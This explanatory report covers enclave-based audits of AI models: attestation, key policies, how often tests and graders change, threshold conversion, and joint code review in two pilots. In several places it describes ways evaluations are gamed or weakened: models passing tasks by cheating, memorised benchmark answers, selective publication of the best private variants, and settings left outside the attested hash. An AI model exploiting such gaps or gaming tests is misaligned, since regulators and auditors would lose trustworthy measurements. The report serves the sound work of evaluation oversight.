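# Updating the tests in enclave-based audits of AI models: frequent changes against stable, jointly verified code

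## How an enclave audit ties a result to one version of the code

An enclave-based audit tests a confidential AI model on hardware that neither the model's owner nor the tester can look into. The developer, which owns the model, supplies the weights (the numbers that training produced), and an outside auditor supplies the test questions and the code that marks the answers. Both send their files, encrypted, into an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor signs a record of which software ran, so a regulator can rely on the score without seeing the weights. This depends on the developer and auditor having approved one exact version of the software in advance.

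Suppose an auditor finds that a grader, the program that marks the model's answers, rejects "12.0" where the answer key has "12". The auditor corrects one line, rebuilds the software and restarts the enclave, which requests the key to the model's weights from the developer's key service. The service compares the new software's image hash, a fingerprint of the software, with the hash in its policy. They differ, so the service withholds the key, as designed, and the audit stops before the model has answered a question. The service checks only whether the hashes match, so it rejects a corrected grader just as it would reject a program that sends the weights to a competitor. Before the audit can continue, someone at the developer has to approve the change, whether or not they read it.

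### The parts of the mechanism

AI developers and auditors both have reasons to keep their material from each other, which Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the mutual privacy problem. A developer may have spent tens of millions of dollars training a model and fears its theft. If an auditor's questions leak, they can end up in the developer's next batch of training data, which may make the test useless. The developer can read, in plain text, every question sent through its ordinary interface. Auditors also need to know which version of the model they tested, since a developer could otherwise submit one version and sell another.

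An enclave lets the two sides combine their secrets without exchanging them. The chip maker burns a secret number into each processor, which the chip uses to derive a signing key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees only encrypted data. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat this protection. In practice, researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by other routes, including physical tampering and side channels (clues such as timing or power use), which is one reason enclave software needs patches.

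The image hash is a short string that a mathematical function computes from the software in the enclave. Any change to the software, however small, gives a different string. Intel's SGX, an early enclave design, computes the hash while the processor loads the program, 256 bytes at a time, and includes the position and access permissions of each page of memory. *MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) points out that loading the same code and data in a different order also gives a different hash. Some platforms report several hashes. On Amazon Web Services' Nitro Enclaves, one covers the whole image file, one the operating-system kernel with its start-up code, and one the application, according to the company's *Cryptographic attestation*. Correcting a grader in the application would change the hashes of the application and the whole file, but not the kernel's.

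Attestation proves the image hash to someone at a distance. The hardware produces a report containing the hash and signs it with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The person relying on the report checks the chain of signatures, checks that the report contains a random number sent a moment earlier (so that nobody can replay an old report), and then compares the hash with the expected one. The report also carries a public key that the enclave created when it booted. Only that enclave can read what the developer or auditor encrypts with that key.

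A reproducible build connects the expected hash to code that a person can read. The same source always compiles to the same binary, bit for bit, so a reviewer who has read the source can compile it and check whether the hashes match. Most enclave software falls short of this. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 enclave deployments and found that ten offered enough information to reproduce the hash, three of those only after the researchers had obtained non-public details from the makers. Of the 12 enclave developers interviewed, 10 gave reproducibility no priority. Some of the causes are minor, such as a timestamp that the compiler writes into the binary. Rebuilding unchanged source can therefore produce a new hash, so a reviewer checking an update cannot assume from a new hash that the code has changed.

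The developer can enforce the comparison by sending the weights encrypted and keeping the key in a key service it controls. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* gives an example in which the policy contains one image hash, and the service decrypts only when the hash in the signed attestation document matches it. Requests fail if they lack a valid document or come from an enclave running in debug mode, whose hashes AWS fills with zeros. The auditor can protect the test questions in the same way, with its own policy.

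### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines these parts into a protocol for testing AI models. The protocol assumes that developers will not share weights, that auditors share their tests only with regulators, and that everything runs on a third party's machines.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the audit code and the audit data.
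2. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer first shrinks it by storing each weight with fewer bits. This also happens in an enclave, which attests that the small model came from the large one.
3. For the audit itself, a new enclave boots from a public base image, generates a key pair, and publishes an attestation of its image hash and public key.
4. The developer compares that hash with the hashes of known, trusted images, checks the chip maker's signature, encrypts the weights to the enclave's key and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the audit code and data.
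5. The enclave decrypts both uploads and runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, a walled-off space that keeps hostile code in either upload from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
6. The audit code puts out one aggregated result. The enclave hashes the model and the audit material, publishes the result with an attestation that binds it to those hashes, and shuts down. The attestation goes into a transparency log, a public record of such documents.
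7. When the public later uses the model, another enclave loads the weights, hashes them, and aborts if the hash differs from the one in the log.

The audit produces a signed statement that a model with this hash, tested by code and data with that hash, inside an enclave with this image hash, got this score. The last step lets users check that the model answering them is the one that got the score.

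Schnabl and colleagues load the audit code after the enclave has booted. In their design, the one-line correction to the grader would change the hash of the audit material but not the image hash, so a key policy that checks only the image hash would still match. But the developer sends its weights to an enclave that will run audit code the developer has never seen, and relies on the sandbox and the single aggregated output to keep the weights from leaking. In the opening case, the grader is part of the image, so the developer has a say over every line, but every edit stops the audit.

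The pseudocode in *Attestable Audits* also leaves work for implementers. It computes a single hash over the audit code and data, so an outsider who compares two results can see that the test changed but not whether the auditor replaced a question or rewrote the grader. It signs the hashes of the model and the audit material but publishes the score beside the signed document, although the paper's prose describes the score as bound to those hashes. An implementation has to include the score in the signed data, or someone could publish a different score next to a genuine attestation.

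### What it cost in 2025, and what GPU enclaves have changed

The prototype ran in AWS Nitro Enclaves on ordinary processors, without a graphics chip (GPU). Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, shrunk to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Generating 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave run therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run; the paper's headline ratio of 21.7 compares the processor without an enclave to the GPU. The enclave produced fewer than two tokens a second. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the shrunken model scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the full-precision version on the GPU.

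Those figures mostly reflect the lack of a GPU, and enclaves now extend to GPUs. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 chip in confidential mode, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1 to 3% with a well-configured system and 30 to 40% with default settings, in tests that included a model spread over eight GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found a loss of 13 to 27% on the B300. Asad, Grunseid, Yin and Wang all work for confidential-computing companies, so their results call for some caution. Both papers agree that the GPU computes at practically full speed and that the loss comes from encrypted traffic between chips and from software not written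 to handle it.

Model size is no longer the barrier it was for Schnabl and colleagues, who wrote that enclaves had no multi-GPU support. Yin and Wang ran confidential workloads across linked GPUs on one server, though they note that users cannot yet attest the software that manages the links or the routing tables inside the switch. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection across a whole rack of 72 GPUs. After two pilots, a tiny one in 2024 and one on a proprietary Google DeepMind model in 2026, Trask and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck had moved from computing overhead to the human work of legal agreements and code review.

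### What attestation does not show

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is any good. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a different work from *Attestable Audits*, repeats Sadeghi and Stüble's 2004 point that a program's hash identifies it but guarantees nothing about what it does. If a grader marks correct answers wrong, the enclave will still accurately attest that this grader ran and gave this score, so the attestation gives a regulator no evidence that the test was sound.

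It is also not evidence that anyone read the code. The policy in the AWS example contains a string of characters. An engineer who spent a week reading the source and one who pasted the string from an email would produce identical policies, which the key service would treat the same way. Approving a change without an inspection capable of finding a fault is rubber-stamping, and the cryptography cannot detect it.

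The hash may also leave out settings that change how a program behaves, such as feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments. An operator can then change the behaviour while the hash stays the same. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a security firm's audit of WhatsApp's enclave design that stressed this weakness (TEE, for trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave). For an AI test, the equivalent settings might be the sampling temperature, the time limit or the number of attempts per task. An auditor who moves such settings out of the measured code to avoid fresh approvals makes updates easier but weakens the attestation.

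Imamura would narrow the gap by running automated checks on the source code inside a second enclave, which attests to the results. A verifier could then learn, without seeing the code, that a security scanner found nothing, for example. The paper takes the quality of the checking tools as given. It also warns that a developer could run many checks and show only the favourable ones, and advises anyone relying on the results to specify in advance which checks and configurations they will accept. Test scores raise the same concern if the test keeps changing, because a developer may have several versions of a score to choose from, and a regulator who specifies the acceptable version in advance has to do so again after every revision.

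### Why an update reopens the question of trust

Chen and Zhang's MAGE lets a group of enclaves, possibly from different developers, recognise one another by hash without a trusted third party. The enclaves cannot simply store each other's finished hashes, because writing enclave A's hash into enclave B changes B's hash, which A must also contain. MAGE instead stores in every enclave a partly finished hash of each member, from which any member can complete the calculation for the others. Changing one enclave therefore means rebuilding them all.

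Chen and Zhang write that they left out support for updates on purpose. New code changes the enclave's identity and how far anyone should trust its behaviour, especially where the developers are not trusted to begin with. In their view, each new version needs a new inspection, and the members of the group should decide again whether to trust it. Chen and Zhang leave ways of making updates easier to future work.

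The usual alternative is to trust the code's signer. SGX reports a second identity next to the image hash, derived from the signer's public key, and Nitro Enclaves can report a hash of the signing certificate. AWS recommends including that certificate in key policies because a condition based on it stays valid when the image changes. Under such a policy the corrected grader would have received the weights at once. Chen and Zhang reject this form of trust because it admits everything the signer has ever signed, including an old version with a known hole. In an enclave audit, the party without the signing key also has no assurance about the next version, which could leak the weights if the auditor holds the key or record the questions if the developer does.

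Their conclusion follows if the parties distrust each other and know nothing about the new version except its hash. Distrust is why they use an enclave, but the second condition is easier to dispute. Two versions of an audit program may differ by one line, which a reviewer who knows the old version can read in a minute. A hash cannot show how similar two programs are, so treating small changes more leniently requires something else, such as a record of the exact difference or a design that limits what the changed part can do.

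### Three speeds

How well an enclave audit handles updates depends on how often the tests change, how quickly people can review the changes, and how quickly security flaws must be fixed.

The auditor decides how often to update the tests, but faces outside pressure to do so when questions leak, models improve until nearly all of them score at the top, or users find bugs in graders. A test is stale if it stays in use after one of these events has made its result misleading. Attestation works equally well for stale tests and good ones.

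Trask and colleagues hope that standard software will eventually bring the human effort of attestation close to zero, and they compare the goal to the lock icon in a web browser. That icon shows that a connection is encrypted, but a fraudulent shop can have one too. Similarly, software can compare hashes instantly, but a person or tool that both sides trust still has to judge whether the code behind a new hash is safe to run. If tests change faster than the code can be reviewed, the two sides can either approve code they have not read or keep using the old test.

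A security fault leaves less room for delay than either. Gloria Z argues that once a vendor has found and patched a firmware vulnerability, everyone should immediately regard deployments on the older version as insecure. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so a verifier can refuse anything below a chosen minimum. Faults in the enclave's own software are harder to handle. The repair changes the image hash, as the corrected grader did, so the repaired enclave cannot obtain the weights until somebody approves it, while the faulty one still can as long as its hash remains in the policy.

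## Why evaluations change so often, and what a change does to scores

Teams that maintain public tests of AI models publish version histories that record what they changed, when, and sometimes how far scores moved as a result. An auditor with a secret test would have to make the same kinds of change, so these histories give a fair idea of how often an enclave audit would need updating. Changes can affect the questions, the grader, the agent software around the model, the sandbox, or the connection to a new model.

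### What changes, and how far scores move

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and editing 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a scoring function had errors or a model could pass by cheating. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR also switched to new software for running the tests, but found that this explained only a small share of the changes in the estimates. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, which were wide (68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5). But because older models'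 horizons fell and newer ones' rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

A change to a prompt can be much smaller. Until 9 October 2026, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running AI tests, sometimes moved the text of a question after the images, even when the test's author had put the text first. The institute's *Changelog* (2026) says baselines "may shift on rerun" after the fix, but doesn't estimate by how much.

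Graders can make large errors. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, checked a mathematics grader in the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing program, by giving it the benchmark's own reference solutions. It marked only about 70% of them correct. After the researchers and the program's developers repaired it, it marked all of them correct. Scores from this grader before 23 August 2025 may therefore be wrong. Graders can also give scores that are too high. Until 6 October 2026, two of Inspect's graders gave full marks whenever the reference answer was empty after clean-up. Some tests use another AI model as the grader, so replacing that model also changes the grader.

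Many tests now put the model inside an agent program, which lets it run commands, read the results and try again. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re ran the May 2026 version of one such test, Terminal-Bench, with the same OpenAI model in two agent programs. Accuracy was up to 29.9 percentage points lower in one of them. The gap closed when they raised the budget for each task, which suggests that the weaker program was slower rather than less capable. METR saw smaller effects when it compared its old testing software with Inspect on the same tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164.

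Faults also occur in the sandbox where the agent works. On 6 May 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine relied on outside material that had changed since the test came out, and eight allowed too little time or computing power for a valid solution to finish reliably. In others the instructions did not match the checks. One task asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but the checker expected Spark SQL. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents before and after, and found that the fixes raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.958). They do not report the effect of the sandbox faults separately.

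The maintainers had frozen the software images of the nine tasks with outside material, but the tasks still fetched things from the internet, and those things changed. Attesting an image hash would not have revealed this, because the hash would have stayed the same. An enclave without internet access avoids the problem but cannot run tasks that need the internet. Faults that let an agent escape from the sandbox are security problems and call for an emergency patch.

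A new model may need new code before a test can run. Inspect's developers added support for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 14 October 2026 and for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra two weeks later. On 15 October they fixed a connection that lost Grok models' reasoning between turns. On 31 October they fixed an error that stopped requests to unfamiliar Claude models if an agent's tools changed. Inspect's changelog gives no scores, but a model that loses its reasoning or gets error messages will do worse for reasons unrelated to its ability. An enclave runner loads the weights itself, so it does not depend on a company's online service, but it still has to format prompts, read tool calls and set output limits in the way each new model expects.

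The maintainers of these tests also sort changes by what has to happen to old results. From version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team marks each update as one of three kinds:

- *Rerun*: the tasks, prompts or resources changed, so the models have to take the test again.
- *Regrade*: only the checker changed, so the maintainers can mark the saved work again.
- *Reuse*: only documentation or similar details changed, so the old scores stand.

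Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* sets a simpler rule for a collection of more than 200 tests that run on Inspect. Each test's version has a number and a letter. The number goes up when scores may no longer be comparable, for example after a change to the questions, the prompt or the grading. The letter advances when only the way of launching the test has changed.

A test can be regraded without being rerun only if the model's answers were saved. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the answers are lost when the enclave shuts down, so correcting one line in a grader would mean running the whole test again, unless the enclave first saves the answers in encrypted form.

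### Whether "weekly" is accurate

People often describe evaluations as changing weekly. Whether they do depends on what one counts.

| What changed | Period | Changes | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, the testing framework | 14 Feb 2025 to 31 Oct 2026 | 223 version numbers | 2.8 days |
| Inspect Evals, a collection of tests | 25 Sep to 23 Nov 2026 | 8 version steps | 7.4 days |
| Terminal-Bench, one test | May 2025 to Aug 2026 | 4 new versions | about 4 months |
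| METR's task suite, one test | Mar 2025 to Nov 2026 | 2 revisions | about 10 months |

The first row compares an older copy of Inspect's *CHANGELOG.md* (2025) with the current one. Releases have continued at a similar pace, with 11 between 6 and 31 October 2026. The second row covers the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Under the collection's *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, the middle number goes up for new tests and features, and only the last number goes up for bug fixes, so the true count of releases may be higher.

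A collection of tests therefore changes about weekly, and the framework under it changes more often, but any single test changes only a few times a year. Most of Inspect's October entries concerned log files, the results viewer and particular online services, and an auditor could skip them. An auditor can stay on one version of the framework for months, but would miss the few changes that affect scores.

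Changes also come in bursts. MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for agents, changed on 19 February 2026, when its maintainers dropped a competition that was no longer available, and again on 26 February, when they raised a time limit to six minutes. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses this case to warn that someone who tests an old model before such an update and a new model after it may credit the new model with a gain that came from the longer time limit. Terminal-Bench went from version 2.1 to 4.0 in under four months. By version 4.0, which Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* describes as a maintenance release, the team was treating the test as software in continuous repair rather than treating each new version as a successor to the last.

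Even at that pace, some known faults remain. Snorkel AI, whose staff helped check Terminal-Bench, says the team fixed many of the reported faults before version 3.0, fixed some only in version 4.0, and left others for later.

New questions are still slow to produce because people have to write them. METR's second revision appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked AI models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

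### What an outdated test costs

To measure how a leaked test affects scores, Schaeffer and colleagues trained dozens of small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) on ordinary text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near the baseline. With about 100 copies, they reached the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero however many copies the model had seen, because the models had memorised the solutions and could not do the mathematics.

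The test contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest's. A leaked test would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data. The experiment gives mixed evidence about the effect at that scale, because larger models gained more from a given number of copies but also lost the advantage sooner when the researchers added fresh text. It is better evidence of how memorisation affects a score than of how much a real leak would add.

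The memorised gains also depended on the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's word choices are. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40 and those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of about 2. Temperature can therefore determine whether a leak inflates the result, yet an auditor might keep it outside the image hash.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports evidence that large models remember parts of a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 real bugs from public software projects. To find out what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 15 turns. All of them could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's model recited details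 of one problem and its fix when given only the task's identification number.

Engineers working for OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably. At least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, often tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that had not memorized the answers could hardly score above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. At that level, a further gain could come from better programming or from memorized answers.

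OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, 18 months after it had published the test, and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. The best scores on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests that let incomplete fixes pass. With both kinds of error, it is hard to know whether a score is too high or too low.

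These tests are public. A secret test in an enclave should leak more slowly, but it may also keep its bugs for longer. Many of the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 began with reports from users, and the Chinese developer Z.AI contributed to 11 of the 28. A secret test has no such users, and the developer of the audited model, who has the strongest reason to complain about an unfair grader, may not see the questions.

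A test can also go stale through saturation, when models become too good for it. Schnabl and colleagues ran MMLU in their enclave. Understanding AI reports that frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, and differences that small could be chance. METR's January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A month later, METR described the new suite as nearly saturated. In May, it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

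When models score near the top of a test, few tasks still separate them, so small choices in the analysis begin to matter. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, its time horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones.

Repeated use also makes a test's scores less reliable, even if no question leaks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The organisers let a few companies test unreleased variants in private and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true value. On a test with a standard error of 2 points, that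 is a gain of about 4 points without any improvement in the model.

Singh and colleagues also found that training on the same kind of question raises scores. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They propose that the organisers publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. An enclave audit needs a similar rule, because the hardware hides the questions but does not limit the number of attempts.

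### Why a regulator needs the scale to hold still

Leaks, bugs and saturation are all reasons to revise a test, but a regulator has a strong reason to leave it alone. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 75 or more on a test of some dangerous ability, and the auditor then replaces the easy questions with harder ones. A model that used to score 78 now scores 66, so the law no longer covers it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

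A fixed test also shows how fast abilities are growing. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model and about 21% for two others. All three would have exceeded a limit of 20%, which no model came near 13 months earlier. If the projects or the judging had changed in that time, it would be unclear how much of the rise came from the models.

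Inspect Evals guidance offers two ways to keep results comparable. Testers can keep using the old version for new models, which preserves its scale but also its faults. Or they can rerun older models on the new version, so that every score comes from the same test. The second method also lets testers convert a threshold from the old version to the new one if they have run the same models on both, which is called an overlap run.

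Take four models that sit both versions of a test:

| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| B | 70 | 59 | −11 |
| C | 78 | 66 | −12 |
| D | 90 | 80 | −10 |

The average change is (−12 − 11 − 12 − 10) / 4 = −11.25. The four changes have a standard deviation of 0.96, so the standard error is 0.96 / √4 = 0.48. A threshold of 75 on the old version therefore becomes 75 − 11.25 = 63.75 on the new one. Models C and D were above the old threshold and are above the new one. If the threshold had stayed at 75, C would have dropped below it.

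The standard error makes the new threshold look more precise than it is. With only four models, a 95% confidence interval for the average change runs about 1.5 points either way, which puts the threshold between 62.2 and 65.3. The next model's score may also shift by more or less than the average, which widens the range to about 3.4 points either way. A regulator would have to decide in advance what happens to a model that scores within this range, such as 65. The calculation also assumes that the change is about the same for weak and strong models, as it is in this example.

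That assumption fails once the old test is saturated. Two models of quite different ability can both score 95 on an easy test and then 60 and 75 on a harder one. One has dropped by 35 points and the other by 20, and nothing in the old scores predicts which will drop by how much. The Terminal-Bench team ran six models on versions 2.1 and 3.0, which amounts to a real overlap run:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Change |
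|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8 | 33.8 | −50.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3 | 17.8 | −61.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 21.1 | −57.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4 | 20.8 | −57.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 | 14.3 | −61.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6 | 14.6 | −60.0 |

The six models' scores spanned about 9 points on the old version and nearly 20 on the new one. Grok 4.5 moved from second place to fourth.

The average change is −58.05, which would turn a threshold of 75 into 16.95. GPT-5.6 Luna was above the old threshold and falls below the new one. Fitting a straight line through the six pairs of scores, which lets strong and weak models shift by different amounts, gives a threshold of 13.2 instead. That puts both Luna and Sonnet 5 above the threshold, although Sonnet 5 was below the old one. The fit depends heavily on Fable 5, the only model far from the others. Without it, the threshold is 14.6, which is exactly Sonnet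 5's score. All three methods are defensible, and the legal status of two models depends on which one the regulator picks. To get a usable conversion, an auditor has to run both tests on the same models while the old test still separates them.

A constant conversion between old and new scores also breaks for reasons other than saturation. In METR's January revision, the estimated time horizon rose by between 7% and 55% for every recent model whose change METR published, but fell by 35% and 57% for the two versions of GPT-4. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI models and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for the models than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.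 Multiplying every old threshold by the same factor would make the thresholds too strict in one part of the scale and too lenient in another.

Overlap runs also take time and cooperation. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model, including about a thousand runs and a manual check for cheating. In January it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. For some old tests, maintainers can run only the tasks that changed, as the Terminal-Bench team allows on its leaderboard. In an enclave audit, each developer in the overlap run would have to release its older model's weights again, to an enclave that runs the new version of the test.

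## What joint review of a change costs, and how it fails

A change to the code in an enclave normally goes through joint review, in which the developer and auditor both inspect it before either lets it run. Two pilots have used this procedure. In both, the parties approved one version of the code, ran it and shut the enclave down. Neither pilot involved reviewing an update, so they provide only indirect evidence of what it takes to approve one.

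### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the privacy software PySyft, ran the first pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial run that used no secret material. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, for the institute's tests.

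Each organisation kept its files on its own server, alongside fake versions in the same format. A researcher at either organisation could write test code against the fakes without seeing the real files. The researcher then submitted the code with policies stating which files it could use, what could leave the enclave and under what conditions it could run. Reviewers on both sides read the code and the policies, checked the enclave's attestation and signed. The enclave fetched the model and the questions only after both sides had signed. It then ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

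Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the computation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so the human steps took almost 27 minutes, or 96% of the total. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues conclude that future research should look for ways to avoid the half hour of agreement, since ordinary engineering can shorten the machine time.

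This review was easier than a real one. Everyone was on the same call, so no one had to wait for a reply. The code was short, the model's architecture was public, and a mistake would have exposed nothing. But the participants were new to the procedure, and a practised team might be quicker. The pilot's organisers also named the time each organisation needed to gather internal approvals as a measure of cost, but published no figure for it. For a large company, getting those approvals could easily be the longest part of the review.

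The participants also found that the procedure exposed too much low-level technical detail, and asked for something simpler. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study from the design research behind the pilot, had pointed to the same difficulty. It drew on interviews and workshops with AI companies, nonprofits, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023, and found that collaborations struggled even when the enclave worked as intended, because people did not understand what the security guarantees meant or how the software would enforce a policy. The researcher designed screens on which each party could see a proposed computation, discuss it and vote yes or no, including a view for people without technical training. Such screens make a veto easier to use, but someone who cannot read the code can only object to what the summary shows.

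### The 2026 pilot

The second pilot, in July and August 2026, used real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit set up to develop audits of AI companies, tested the model on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how OpenMined's software handled submitting, approving and running each party's code.

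One party starts and pays for the enclave, which lets it switch the machine off but gives it no other privilege. Both parties check the attestation, then upload their code and secret files. Each reads the other's submission and approves or rejects it, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. A party may black out parts of its code if an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts call only functions that cannot send data out of the enclave.

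Google could not meet that condition. It would have had to rebuild the software that runs Flash-Lite entirely from open-source components, which Trask and colleagues judged too large an engineering task for the project. Some proprietary functions therefore remained in the software, and AVERI could not read them or rely on the automatic check. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

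The unread code put AVERI's prompts at risk, since a hidden function might in principle have copied them to Google. Other safeguards also depended on Google. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. The source of the enclave's operating system is public, but each build takes private signing keys as an input, so outsiders cannot rebuild it and compare hashes. There is no sign that anything leaked, but the protection was weaker than the design is meant to provide.

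AVERI rubber-stamped the functions it had not read. Unlike a careless reviewer, it knew what it had not seen, and the parties published that fact, but the attestation does not record any of this.

The stakes were also low. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Flash-Lite had been generally available since July 2025, and AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report instead of publishing a safety score. No release date depended on the result. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to become particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. In those tests, an auditor would find it harder to accept unread code, but also harder to refuse it if refusing meant having no test at all. From January 2028, an Illinois law will also require AI developers with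 more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance.

AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the model's answers themselves, outside the joint procedure, so AVERI could have corrected a marking error without Google's approval. But Google had to let the answers leave the enclave in a form that AVERI could read, and the attestation does not cover whether AVERI marked them properly.

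Trask and colleagues do not report how many hours the legal agreements and the code review took. The half-hour call in 2024 is still the only published timing of joint review in an enclave audit. OpenMined reports that one practical problem in its partnerships has been organisations installing new versions at different times, which suggests that keeping two parties on the same approved code takes additional work.

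### What a thorough inspection takes

The best evidence of how much work careful reading takes comes from a neighbouring field. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute, a system that handles AI requests from people's phones inside enclaves and other protected hardware. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it between April and September 2025. The architecture took 21 of those days, encryption and attestation took 20, and other components, including the server that receives users' requests, took 44. Writing the public summary took the remaining 15.

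The review left out the enclave platform and the apps on the phone, and the consultants said their coverage of several components was limited. They found problems in each of the projects, mostly minor, including a timing side channel that could under some conditions reveal which user had sent a request. Google reported that it had fixed some of the problems and was working on others.

Those fixes change the code, so they create more work for the next inspection. The consultants reviewed one of the libraries at a single recorded version, and any repair to it produces a version they have not reviewed.

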